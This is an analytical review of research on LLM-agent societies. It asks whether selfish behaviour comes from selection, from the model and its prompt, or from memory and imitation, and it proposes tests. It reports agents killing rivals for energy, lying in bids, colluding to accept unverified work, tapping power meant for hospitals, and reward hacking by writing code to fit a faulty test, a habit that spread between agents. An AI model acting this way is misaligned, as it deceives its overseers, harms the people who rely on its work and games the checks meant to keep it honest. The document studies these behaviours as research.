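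"Selection" can also mean choosing among rules. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a "variation-selection-retention loop" in which language-model agents propose norms, vote on them, and then all receive the winning norm. The researchers state that they do not copy parameters between these agents. One norm may beat another, but since every agent receives the same one, no agent leaves more copies than another.

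### How many generations pass?

Papers usually give a run's length in steps or rounds, and a long run may contain few generations. Dividing the number of newcomers by the population size gives a rough count of generations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* kept a population of twenty agents for 25 rounds. One of its markets replaced an average of 0.74 agents a round, or about 18 in total, which is slightly less than one complete turnover. The other replaced 1.99 a round, or about two and a half turnovers. If the log records parents, tracing each lineage gives an exact count. A single generation is enough for a response to selection, as in the ten-agent example earlier, but a trait that builds up over successive changes needs more.

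Some work that uses the word "evolve" involves no copying of agents. In *Evolving Deception: When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins* (2026), agents rewrite themselves to win bids against competitors, so each one changes during its own lifetime. The paper also reports a "directional drift" towards deception. This may confuse readers who know the term from genetics, where drift means change through chance in who gets copied and has no preferred direction.

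### The Survival Arena

Pasichnyk (2026) claims in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* that "sexual selection" eliminates aggression, which sounds like a result about selection. The study's main subject is the Yerkes-Dodson law, a finding from psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. To look for a similar effect in language models, Pasichnyk built the Survival Arena, a grid on which 16 agents gather food and tokens. All the agents run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and get no advice about strategy. Each has six ability scores, such as strength, speed and charisma, which add up to 30 points. An agent uses up some food every turn, called upkeep, and dies if it has none left.

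A later version adds reproduction. Eight agents are "providers", who can propose to have offspring, and eight are "choosers", who accept or refuse. An offspring's ability scores are the average of its parents' scores plus a small random change. Pasichnyk ran this version once. The agents tried to reproduce 17 times, produced three offspring and made no attacks. Pasichnyk compares this with a run of the older version at the same upkeep, which had 76 attacks.

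The reproduction version gets further through the six questions than many societies do. Its agents differ at the start, new ones arrive, and each newcomer inherits a set of abilities from two particular parents, with variation. It does not inherit a strategy or a temperament. Abilities might still affect aggression, since strength sets how much damage an attack does and the model can read its own scores, but Pasichnyk did not test whether strong agents attack more. Three newcomers in a population of 16 are also only about a fifth of one generation. Even if aggression had passed perfectly from parent to child, they could have changed the share of aggressive agents among all 19 by no more than 16 percentage points.

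More simply, selection cannot explain the zero because the founders made no attacks either, from the first turn on. Every agent in the run scored zero for aggression, so the covariance between aggression and number of offspring is exactly zero, and so is the change between parents and offspring. The drop from 76 to 0 is a difference between two groups of founders, neither descended from the other.

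What differed between those groups was the world they were in:

| | Without reproduction | With reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Food upkeep per turn | 2 | 2 |
| Grid | 9 × 9 | 7 × 7 |
| Length of run | 60 turns | 40 turns |
| Extra actions | None | Send messages, reproduce |
| Agents alive at the end | 3 of 16 | 12 of 19 |
| Attacks | 76 | 0 |

Three differences could affect how often agents fight. The shorter run left less time for attacks. The smaller grid could increase fighting, because agents must share a square to fight and are more likely to do so on a crowded board, or reduce it, because food is closer. An attack uses one token, and in the reproduction version agents can use tokens for messages and offspring instead.

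The figure of 76 is also near the top of a wide range. In Pasichnyk's full results, six runs without reproduction at an upkeep of 2 had 10, 22, 33, 58, 76 and 85 attacks. Five of the six had the same number of food and token sites. The count can evidently vary a lot without reproduction, because of changes between versions of the simulator or chance.

Still, the zero probably isn't a fluke, because all 21 runs without reproduction had at least one attack, including a run that lasted only eight turns. The new rules may well have made the agents more peaceful. Pasichnyk suggests that they "decide" that attacking potential mates or their offspring is counterproductive. That is a reasonable guess about how a fixed model responds to a new situation, but it doesn't depend on which agents left more copies. "Sexual selection" here is the name of a set of rules. In Darwin's sense, it would mean that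 some trait became more common because the agents that had it got more mates.

Pasichnyk acknowledges in the limitations section that most configurations had only one run and that agents do not inherit strategies from earlier games, and plans to let them do so in future work. The abstract is less careful, describing a setting in which "all agents survive but not all reproduce", although seven of the 19 died. A better test of the claim would run the 7 × 7 version several times with the option to reproduce and several times without it, changing nothing else. If there were no attacks only when agents could reproduce, that would show that the option has a pacifying effect.

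### Four kinds of society

These questions divide agent societies into four groups. In some, the same agents stay from start to finish. In others, agents die and nobody replaces them. In a few, agents reproduce but pass on nothing known to shape behaviour. In the rest, they pass on something that does. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an experiment of this last kind with the donor game, in which players choose whether to give something up to benefit another player. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the better-performing half of the agents survive each generation, and new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

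| Kind of society | Work | What happens to agents |
|---|---|---|
| No turnover | Piatti and colleagues' fishery | The same five agents stay, even after the lake collapses |
| | *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* | Identical agents diverge through memory and interaction |
| | *Evolving Deception* | Agents rewrite themselves |
| Death only | Rehm's fishery | Agents that cannot cover their costs leave for good |
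| | Hansen and colleagues | Agents shut down at zero energy, and donations can restart them |
| | Akkil and colleagues | Agents die by starvation or vote, and none arrived |
| | Pasichnyk, without reproduction | Agents starve or die in fights |
| Reproduction without inheritance of behaviour | Masumori and Ikegami | Newcomers learn their parent's name |
| | Pasichnyk, with reproduction | Newcomers get a blend of their parents' abilities |
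| Inheritance of something that shapes behaviour | *TerraLingua* | Newcomers get their parent's personality scores, slightly changed |
| | Zhou and colleagues | Newcomers get their parent's moral type |
| | *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | Newcomers get a rewritten copy of a parent's prompt |
| | Vallinder and Hughes | Newcomers get advice from survivors |
| | Willis and colleagues | Users copy the model and attitude of better-paid peers |

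Selection can lastingly change newcomers' behaviour only in the last group, apart from the indirect routes described earlier, such as texts that outlive their authors or a researcher who fills the next run with the winners. Even in that group, selection may not have caused such a change, and if it did, it may not have favoured selfishness.

Changing a setting can move a platform from one group to another. One version of *TerraLingua* removes the personality scores, so its agents differ only in what has happened to them. Births continue, but that version belongs with Masumori and Ikegami's world unless the texts that agents leave behind carry habits from one generation to the next. The Survival Arena could move in the other direction if a test found that agents with high strength scores attack more often. That would mean its offspring inherit something that affects aggression, and a run of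 several hundred turns with many births could show selection for or against it.

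## Test whether the model and its prompt already explain the behaviour

Reading the code can rule selection out, but it does not show what made the agents selfish. The easiest explanation to test is the disposition they started with, because the test needs only one agent. A researcher puts an agent with no memories into the situation where the society's agents behaved selfishly and records what it does. If it attacks or over-harvests at the first opportunity, the events of the run are not needed to explain why others like it did the same.

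### Setting up the test

Suppose that agents in a run started killing each other in month ten. For each attack, the log records the attacker's energy, the food in view, the neighbours and the exact prompt. The researcher rebuilds that moment with the memory left empty, asks the model for a single action, and repeats the request many times because sampling makes the answer vary. It helps to replace the neighbours with scripts that do nothing, so that other models' actions cannot affect the answer. The share of replies that are attacks estimates the model's disposition to attack in that situation.

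The researcher then changes one thing at a time. Swapping the model while keeping the prompt identical shows how much the behaviour depends on the weights. Removing or rewriting a line of the system prompt shows how much it depends on the instructions. The researcher can also keep the rules the same and change the framing, which is the story around them, such as whether the agents are in a game. Adding food shows how strongly the agents react to scarcity.

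At temperature zero, repeated requests return nearly the same reply, so forty of them provide little more evidence than one. The researcher therefore has to vary details that should not matter, such as the agents' names or which side the neighbour stands on.

### Two starving agents

Masumori and Ikegami ran trials close to this design, placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent uses one unit per step when it stays still and two when it moves, so both will soon die, and killing the other only delays the killer's own death. They ran the trials with eight models, under the default prompt and again with the added sentence about being a player in a simulation game.

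The percentages looked like sixths, and the sharing figures support six trials for each model and prompt. In the game version, GPT-4o agents shared energy in 16.7% of trials, with an average of 0.5 shares per trial and a standard deviation of 1.22. One trial with three shares and five trials with none give those figures, and other entries fit six trials just as well. The results then look like this:

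| Model | Trials with an attack, default prompt | Trials with an attack, game prompt | Trials with sharing, default prompt | Trials with sharing, game prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 6 |
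| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked under either prompt. In many trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died. The differences in behaviour must come from the models themselves, or from chance.

Chance could well explain some of these differences. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku really attacked equally often, a gap as large as five trials to none would turn up in only about 1.5% of such comparisons, by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The effect of the game sentence on GPT-4o is less certain, since a gap as large as five to one would turn up about 8% of the time if the sentence did nothing. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figure is 18%. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in 50% of trials under both prompts, but framing may still affect it, because three attacks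 in six trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A model with a zero in the table may also attack sometimes, since one that attacked in 40% of trials would still produce six peaceful ones about one time in twenty.

In their discussion, Masumori and Ikegami write that Gemini-2.5-Flash stopped attacking only under the default prompt, but their table shows the opposite. They also conclude that aggression appeared only in larger models, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger ones, never attacked.

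The prompt doesn't tell agents to survive, but it is less neutral than that suggests. It states that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero, and it lists the option to "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their energy. The reply form has an optional line for naming a target and a request for the agent's thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami also tried "attack and eliminate" and plain "attack", and found similar tendencies, though they give no figures. All three wordings offer attack as a source of energy at every step, so GPT-4o didn't have to come up with violence itself. The act is still selfish on the behavioural definition, but a fair prompt swap would also change how the options describe the reward.

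The percentages also cover whole trials, not just first actions. One quoted agent attacked after the other agent had ignored its message, and another attacked after the other agent had attacked it. Both attacks therefore followed a few steps of interaction, so anyone repeating the trials should report first actions separately.

Even so, the same models attacked in a larger society as in the short default trials. In runs of 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked and GPT-4.1-mini did not. We would expect this if the agents had the tendency from the start.

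These results don't justify attributing a general survival instinct to the models, though, because behaviour in one situation may not carry over to another. In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told single agents to fetch a treasure, in some trials with a lethal poison zone in the way. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe and in a third of trials when it was poisoned. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had attacked in half of its starvation trials, crossed the poison every time, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had been generous, mostly refused.

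### A growing population that is not adapting

The same paper describes "exponential population growth" over 200 steps and varied "reproductive strategies" in a run with GPT-4o-mini. The run could not have shown anything about selfishness, because food was plentiful and the agents had no option to attack or share. It also illustrates how a fixed disposition can produce population curves that look like evolution.

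Suppose births exceed deaths by an average of 0.02 per agent per step. The population then multiplies by 1.02 every step and is about 52 times as large after 200 steps. Growth is exponential because the rate per agent stays the same. If later agents were better adapted than the founders, the rate would rise and the population would grow faster than exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, the curve would bend upwards instead of forming a straight line. Masumori and Ikegami also found very few deaths, so survival can have differed little between agents.

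The varied timing, with some agents saving far more than the 150 units of energy that reproduction uses, also has a simple explanation. Masumori and Ikegami found that the variance of an agent's energy at reproduction rose with its average raised to the power 1.80, which they compare with Taylor's law, a pattern ecologists find in animal populations. But the 150-unit minimum would produce some relationship of this kind by itself. An agent whose average is close to 150 can't vary much, because it can't reproduce below 150, while one that sometimes waits has both a higher average and a wider spread.

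Sampling, nearby food and the agents' own notes can produce this variety from one prompt. It would matter to selection only if the offspring of patient savers were patient too, but a newcomer learns its parent's name, not how long the parent waited. Offspring born into the same rich patch of food might still resemble their parents, but the resemblance would come from their shared location.

### Whether newer models show the same pattern

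The starvation trials used models from 2024 and 2025. Later studies of shared resources and similar dilemmas found that behaviour still depends heavily on the model and the prompt. None of them repeated the starvation trials, so they do not show how often current models would kill a starving neighbour.

The strategies that Willis and colleagues collected for their study of imitation provide an unusually clean test, because the models wrote them before any play began. Each of three models wrote 512 strategies under a collective attitude and 512 under a selfish one, and then turned them into code. The researchers ran the code against every possible sequence of other players' choices in a seven-round game for four, 5,461 situations in all. In the game with a shared resource, cooperating means harvesting with restraint:

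| Model | Cooperation when told to be collective | Cooperation when told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% |

The instruction moved GPT-5.4 Mini by 52 percentage points and the other two models by little more than 20. Gemini told to be collective was only slightly more restrained than Claude told to be selfish, a much smaller difference than the prompts alone would suggest.

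The weights can matter even more. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two populations of 100 agents in a world where survival depends on trading sugar for spice. Both populations got the same prompt, which described a self-interested exploiter. One ran on the open model Qwen3-14B, and the other ran on the same model after extra training on examples of cooperative argument from a different game. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and the untrained agents 21.6%, and 85% of the trained agents avoided starvation, against 13% of the untrained. An observer who saw only the untrained population might well have blamed the harsh world, but the trained population lived under the same rules.

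Framing still matters too, but it is easy to change the payoffs by accident when changing the framing. Hsing and colleagues had two teams choose ten times between cooperating and betraying each other, with a joint score that could run from −150 to 150. GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 150 when the choice was between the colours black and red, and also when it was set in a story about sharing vaccines. It scored −60 when the story was about rival laboratories deciding whether to publish their safety research. But the stories also changed the payoffs. In the abstract version, betraying a cooperative partner doubles a team's gain from 3 points to 6. In a story about climate policy, it only raises the number of people protected from about 250,000 to 300,000, so the temptation to betray is much weaker. A strict framing test would change the words and keep the payoffs the same.

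*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models, with teams of five copies of one model picking apples in an orchard. A picked tree bears again only if other apples remain nearby, so a team that strips a patch kills it. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, played with the same fixed instructions. Every team exhausted the orchard, but the Claude Opus 5.5 teams took much longer. The other teams stripped it early in every trial, including the first, when no agent had notes from a previous trial. Most of these teams earned little more than a script that eats apples as fast as it can.

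That is a large difference in disposition between 2026 models. It is less clear how selfish the behaviour is, because the regrowth rules were hidden and some agents may have misjudged them. The comparison also rests on three random set-ups per model, and the notes that agents carried between trials affected later trials.

Model swaps inside a full society are harder to interpret. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives crime counts for the five Emergence World towns described earlier. The Claude town had none in 15 days and the Gemini town had 683. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but each model had only one town, and an early theft can set off many more. In the mixed town, Claude agents committed theft and intimidation. Their behaviour evidently depended on their neighbours as well as their weights, so a fresh-agent test would have to include those neighbours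 to reproduce it.

### Reacting to scarcity

People most often invoke selection when resources are scarce, so scarcity is worth testing separately by swapping models. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a world where each had to keep a power supply going for 13 turns. Agents could draw on a shared battery or tap a grid that yielded far more power, but the prompt warned that the grid served hospitals and homes. The study gave eleven models the same neutral prompt and varied how much power was available.

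Some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly ever tapped the grid, even when they were about to run out of power. Others tapped it up to 36 times in a simulation when they had enough power to survive without it. Shortage made nearly half of the models tap it substantially more often. So both an agent's starting level of selfishness and its response to shortage depend on the model.

It is important to measure what agents do as well as what happens to the resource. An experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which varied only how fast an electricity reserve refilled, shows why. It is a good test of disposition because agents saw the current state of the reserve but no record of anyone's past withdrawals. The group needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. When the reserve could refill by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours, none of the three models ever let it close a round below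 the level at which it refills fastest, but when it could refill by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, 29 of 30 runs drained it almost completely.

The agents may hardly have reacted to scarcity at all, although the result looks like greed under pressure. In the first half of the scarce runs, the GPT-5.4-mini groups asked for 1.04 times the maximum refill, or about 9.5 kilowatt-hours a round, and the Grok-4.3 groups asked for about 10.2. Both figures are slightly below what the groups needed. Only the Gemini-3.1-flash-lite groups, at about 13.6, asked for more than they needed. Agents that keep meeting their ordinary needs will preserve a fast-filling reserve and drain a slow one without changing their behaviour. They failed because they did not cut back enough. Gemini did better when set to reason at greater length, with its average shortfall falling from 46% to 10% of that fastest-refilling level,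 but GPT and Grok did not improve.

Scarcity can create selection pressure by making selfish agents outlive or out-reproduce the rest. But an agent that grabs more when food is short is following a rule, fixed by its weights and prompt, that gives one behaviour when food is plentiful and another when it is scarce. Some would still call this selection pressure, much as Hansen and colleagues compared their agents' shutdowns to selection. But a thermostat also turns on the heating when a room gets cold, and the cold has not selected for warmer thermostats. In the electricity experiment, no agent died and none was copied, so there was nothing for selection to act on.

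Restoring the food helps to distinguish a fixed reaction to scarcity from selection. A fixed reaction should reverse in the same agents as soon as supplies recover. If scarcity has changed which kinds of agent make up the population, the change will outlast the shortage, as the deep beaks of the Daphne Major finches outlasted the drought. Memory can also keep agents selfish after the food returns, so a cleaner test compares fresh agents given plenty of food with fresh agents given little. Competition may also have shaped the disposition before the run, while developers were building and choosing models, but that selection would have acted on a different population.

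### How many trials, and what to conclude

Suppose that agents attack in 20% of encounters in the first month of a run and in 50% by the tenth, when food is scarce. To see whether scarcity accounts for the rise, a researcher has to be able to tell an attack rate of 20% from one of 50% in fresh agents. The usual formula for the number of trials in each condition is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

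where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.2 and 0.5, n comes to 39. Fisher's exact test is stricter and needs about 45. Six trials per condition would detect this difference in only about one experiment in thirty. A gap as wide as the one between GPT-4o's two prompts needs only about ten.

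Showing that two rates are the same takes more trials. If late-run agents and fresh agents both attack about half the time in 45 trials each, the true rates could still differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 10 points takes about 190 trials each. This is practical for fresh agents, because their trials are independent and need only one request each. Within a society, one raid affects the next, so encounters are not independent and the late-run rate should come from many separate runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treated each whole run as a single observation for this reason.

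The test is to put fresh agents, with the founders' model and prompt, into the conditions of the tenth month. If they attack about as often as the society's own agents do, within a margin chosen in advance, the disposition explains the behaviour and there is no rise left for selection to explain. If they attack clearly less often, the disposition explains only part of it. In the example, if fresh agents attacked at a rate of 30%, the shortage of food would account for 10 points of the 30-point rise, and something that happened during the run would have to account for the other 20.

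## Test whether memory and imitation during the run explain it

If fresh agents attack less often than agents that lived through the run, something that happened during the run explains the difference, but it need not be selection. By the tenth month, agents that began identical have had different experiences, and the world around them has changed. Either can make them more selfish, even if none of them has died or reproduced.

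### What changes while the weights stay the same

Food may become scarce and neighbours may turn hostile during the run, so even an agent with an empty memory could be in a harder situation in month ten than in month one.

Meanwhile, each agent's record of past betrayals grows. Liu and colleagues found that longer records often reduced cooperation. In one experiment, they paired an agent that could see the last two rounds with a copy of the same model that could see the last eighty. In a game of mutual trust, the Llama-4-Scout copy with the long record cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner. They also counted words in the agents' written reasoning. As records grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common.

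Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, saw a related pattern among agents that move around and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. As memory length increased, the model's reasoning about the memory became more negative and the agents cooperated less. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a choice, so the experiments that changed the record itself are stronger evidence than either analysis of words.

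The record can do harm even if it contains no betrayals. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking.

Some agents also carry a description of themselves that changes during the run. Hsing and colleagues gave the agents in their sugar-and-spice world an identity score, from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism, and ratings from 1 to 5 for values such as cooperation. After each encounter, an agent reflects on how fair the encounter was and can move its score by up to 0.1 either way. In one population, all 100 agents started neutral, with a score of 0 and ratings of 3. Over 100 time steps, the average cooperation rating fell to 2.38 and 75% of the agents starved. The share of encounters that ended in a trade fell from about half in the first 20 steps to 17.9% in steps 61 to 80.

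The researchers report that a completed trade raised the identity score by about 0.07 and a rejected one lowered it by about 0.03, so the average score falls whenever fewer than 30% of encounters end in a trade (0.3 × 0.07 = 0.7 × 0.03). The neutral agents' trade rate dropped below 30% after the first twenty steps. A few early failures could therefore start a self-reinforcing decline.

Individual agents' ratings fit this account. Among agents that completed five trades or fewer, the cooperation rating fell by 1 point and the self-interest rating rose by 1.32. Among the twelve agents with more than twenty trades, the cooperation rating rose by 0.75. Survivor sorting can't explain these changes, because each is measured from the agent's own starting point. But an agent that became suspicious early would also trade less, so the comparison doesn't show whether the low trading came before or after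 the change in attitude. The score may also record a change in behaviour without causing it. An experimenter could test this by altering the score and leaving the rest of the agent's memory unchanged.

In *Evolving Deception*, the agents rewrite their own instructions. Two agents bid for a job, each knowing its own true skills, costs and deadlines. A client agent chooses a winner from what the bidders say, and an auditing agent that knows the truth counts the falsehoods. After a session of five rounds, a bidder reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its strategy once. The researchers tested six models on 50 jobs. These are the results for three of them when the instructions did not mention lying:

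| Model | Turns containing a falsehood, before | After | Contests won, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 78% | 6% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52% | 68% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54% | 70% | 4% | 36% |

Falsehoods became more common in all six models, but 84% to 94% of sessions already contained at least one before any rewriting. The figures from before the rewriting also match those of bidders that made a single blind proposal. A control group that bid again with its old instructions would help show how much of the change came from the new instructions.

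*Evolving Deception* calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, that means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Showing this requires a population in which strategies spread or die out. Here, no agent copied another, so the result is individual learning. It would become relevant to selection if a simulator gave the rewritten instructions to new agents.

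### Branching one run into several

Five continuations of the same run can separate these influences. The experimenter saves the society at a chosen month, including the world, every prompt, every memory and every conversation history. Then the experimenter restarts it from that point several times, changing one thing each time:

1. Continue the run unchanged, several times over. Sampling makes each continuation different, and the spread between them shows how much variation to expect from chance.
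2. Clear every agent's memory and leave the world alone. This puts fresh agents into the late-stage world.
3. Clear one agent's memory and leave the others intact. Its behaviour shows how neighbours with long memories affect a newcomer.
4. Copy an experienced agent's memory into a fresh agent and put that agent in the first-month world. If it attacks much more often than other fresh agents there, the memory is enough to cause attacks without any shortage.
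5. Keep all the memories but block messages. A fall in attacks shows that what agents tell each other matters. They can still learn by watching, so a further continuation should hide other agents' actions too.

"Memory" here has to include everything the simulator adds to the context. If the experimenter clears an agent's notes but leaves its conversation history, or a noticeboard full of old accusations, the agent still has information from earlier in the run.

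In an invented example, attacks rise from 10% of encounters in the first month to 40% in the tenth. When the experimenter clears every memory in the tenth month, the agents attack in 35% of encounters. Subtracting as before attributes 25 percentage points of the rise to circumstances and 5 to memory.

That split depends on the order of the subtraction. Suppose the experimenter also puts agents with ten months of memories back into the first-month world, and they attack 22% of the time:

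| Attack rate (invented figures) | First-month world | Tenth-month world |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh agents | 10% | 35% |
| Agents with ten months of memories | 22% | 40% |

Memory adds 12 points when food is plentiful and 5 when it is scarce, perhaps because most agents that would attack already do so from hunger alone. If memory is added first, it accounts for 12 points and circumstances for 18. Reporting all four rates avoids having to choose which to add first.

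The 5-point share is also hard to measure. By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing 10% from 35% takes about 43 independent encounters per condition, but distinguishing 35% from 40% takes about 1,470. With a few hundred encounters, an experimenter couldn't rule out that memory added nothing in the tenth month.

### What clearing and moving memories has shown

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's work. Agents were allowed to accept a partner's work only after reading a complete log, which was always too long for the message channel, but a reward favoured accepting anyway. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's unverified work, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models.

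With the reward switched off, clearing both agents' memories stopped them from accepting unverified work in every history. Deleting only the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons given for verdicts left the practice in place in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and deleted part. So memory may still be the cause even if a partial wipe changes nothing. When Cahyono cleared only one agent's memory, that agent never accepted unverified work, while its partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

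Lifting the message limit also curbed the practice. When Cahyono did this so that complete logs fitted, agents with intact memories accepted planted faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none for agents with cleared memories. The practice needed both the memories and the message limit, so there is no single way to divide it into percentages caused by each.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that moved memories between agents. Fifty agents posted and messaged each other with no assigned goal, and the researchers added one more with a strongly authoritarian persona. Ordinary agents given its memories moved about 60% of the way towards it on a battery of personality measures. Those given its persona text instead moved almost as far. The two effects add up to more than 100%,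 so they must overlap, much as hunger and memory do in the invented example.

The researchers also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, one of them an authoritarian agent that had stopped acting, and continued the run. The agent that received the authoritarian agent's history took no actions in 45 turns, but it took 49 actions in 43 turns when the run continued with its own history. All the transplants used the same authoritarian agent, and the agents were not competing for resources. The experiment therefore shows that a transplant can change an agent's behavior, but it doesn't show that memories make agents selfish.

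Agents whose memories are cleared every round may be more selfish than agents that keep a short record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games that Liu and colleagues ran, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 47.4% of the time when it could see no past rounds and 99.1% when it could see one. The experimenter should therefore clear memories once, let them build up again, and compare the agents' behavior with their behavior in the first months of the original run, when their records were just as short.

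Cutting messages can also have a large effect. In the game in which teams of five vote to cooperate or betray, Hsing and colleagues found that one agent trained to argue for cooperation raised its team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the trained agent could state its vote but not its reasons, the rate fell to 38%. Messages can spread selfishness too. One agent trained to argue for betrayal reduced cooperation in a population of Llama-3.1-8B agents from 62% to 13%.

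These effects can outlast the agent that caused them. When the researchers replaced three trained agents with untrained ones, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the usual level. But the untrained agents could see the outcomes of earlier rounds, so the researchers could not tell whether the other agents had adopted a norm or were responding to a good record. They suggest starting a new game to find out.

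### Cheating that spreads between agents

The clearest evidence of copying comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to write code, but one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

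Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, which labelled passing code as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Contagion alone does not explain the result. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents in teams already cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, so that part is a prompt effect. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

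Vaid also followed a single cheat through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent except the planted one cheated.

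The habit of cheating lasted only while agents kept their context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance alone would produce nearly one time in five. In this version of the transplant test, the notes passed on little or none of the habit.

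The experiment has the same structure as a society in which one agent's successful raid leads others to raid, although cheating a test is not quite selfishness between agents, because it harms whoever needed working code, not a teammate.

### When a tactic has descendants

The argument about heredity is harder to apply when agents copy one another. If one agent raids its neighbour, a second agent copies it, and a third learns from the second, the tactic is inherited even though no agent has offspring.

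A tactic may spread through social contagion, in which agents pick it up because they are exposed to it, or through cultural selection, in which the tactics that work best gain more users. Both can produce the same rising curve in the tactic's use.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* sets out what the second process requires: variation, selection and retention. In the version with simple rule-following agents, variation comes from small random changes to copied strategies. Selection comes from copying peers that earn more, and retention comes from a group norm that carries over to the next round. An agent i that meets a random peer k adopts its strategy with probability

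Pr(i copies k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ)))

where P is an agent's recent average payoff and δ sets how much payoff matters. With δ = 1, an agent copies a peer that has earned 2 more with probability 0.88, and one that has earned 2 less with probability 0.12. With δ = 0, the probability is always 0.5, so strategies spread regardless of how well they work.

The language-model agents in the same framework, which vote on norms, do not follow this formula. The researchers treat the proposals and random sampling as variation, the vote and the agents' responses to peers' results as selection, and the broadcast of the winning norm as retention. This is a kind of selection among norms, but agents may vote for a norm because it sounds fair, not because it brings higher payoffs. Broadcasting one winner also removes the differences between the agents' norms every round, so any further change has to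 start with a new proposal.

In other societies, an experimenter can tell contagion from cultural selection mainly by testing whether payoff affects what agents copy. The experimenter can show agents the same tactics many times while shuffling the earnings displayed beside them. If agents mostly copy whichever tactic appears to have earned more, δ is above zero and tactics are competing on results. If they copy a raid equally often whatever earnings are displayed, mere exposure is enough to explain the copying.

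Vaid's experiments found some of both. About 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and 68% did so when also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, yet 34% of the agents that saw one cheated. Even a rejected cheat showed them a method that passed the faulty test, and they could run that test themselves, so they may have been responding to a payoff that the label did not reflect.

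A successful tactic also persists only if agents copy it faithfully enough. Suppose that users of a rare tactic attract twice as many imitators as the average agent. If 60% of those imitators end up with the same tactic, it leaves 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many users as an average one and spreads. If only 40% do, the figure is 0.8 and the tactic dies out. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the trick of fitting the answer to the test spread but the particular program did not. This counts as faithful copying if the experimenter is tracking the trick, but not if they are tracking the program.

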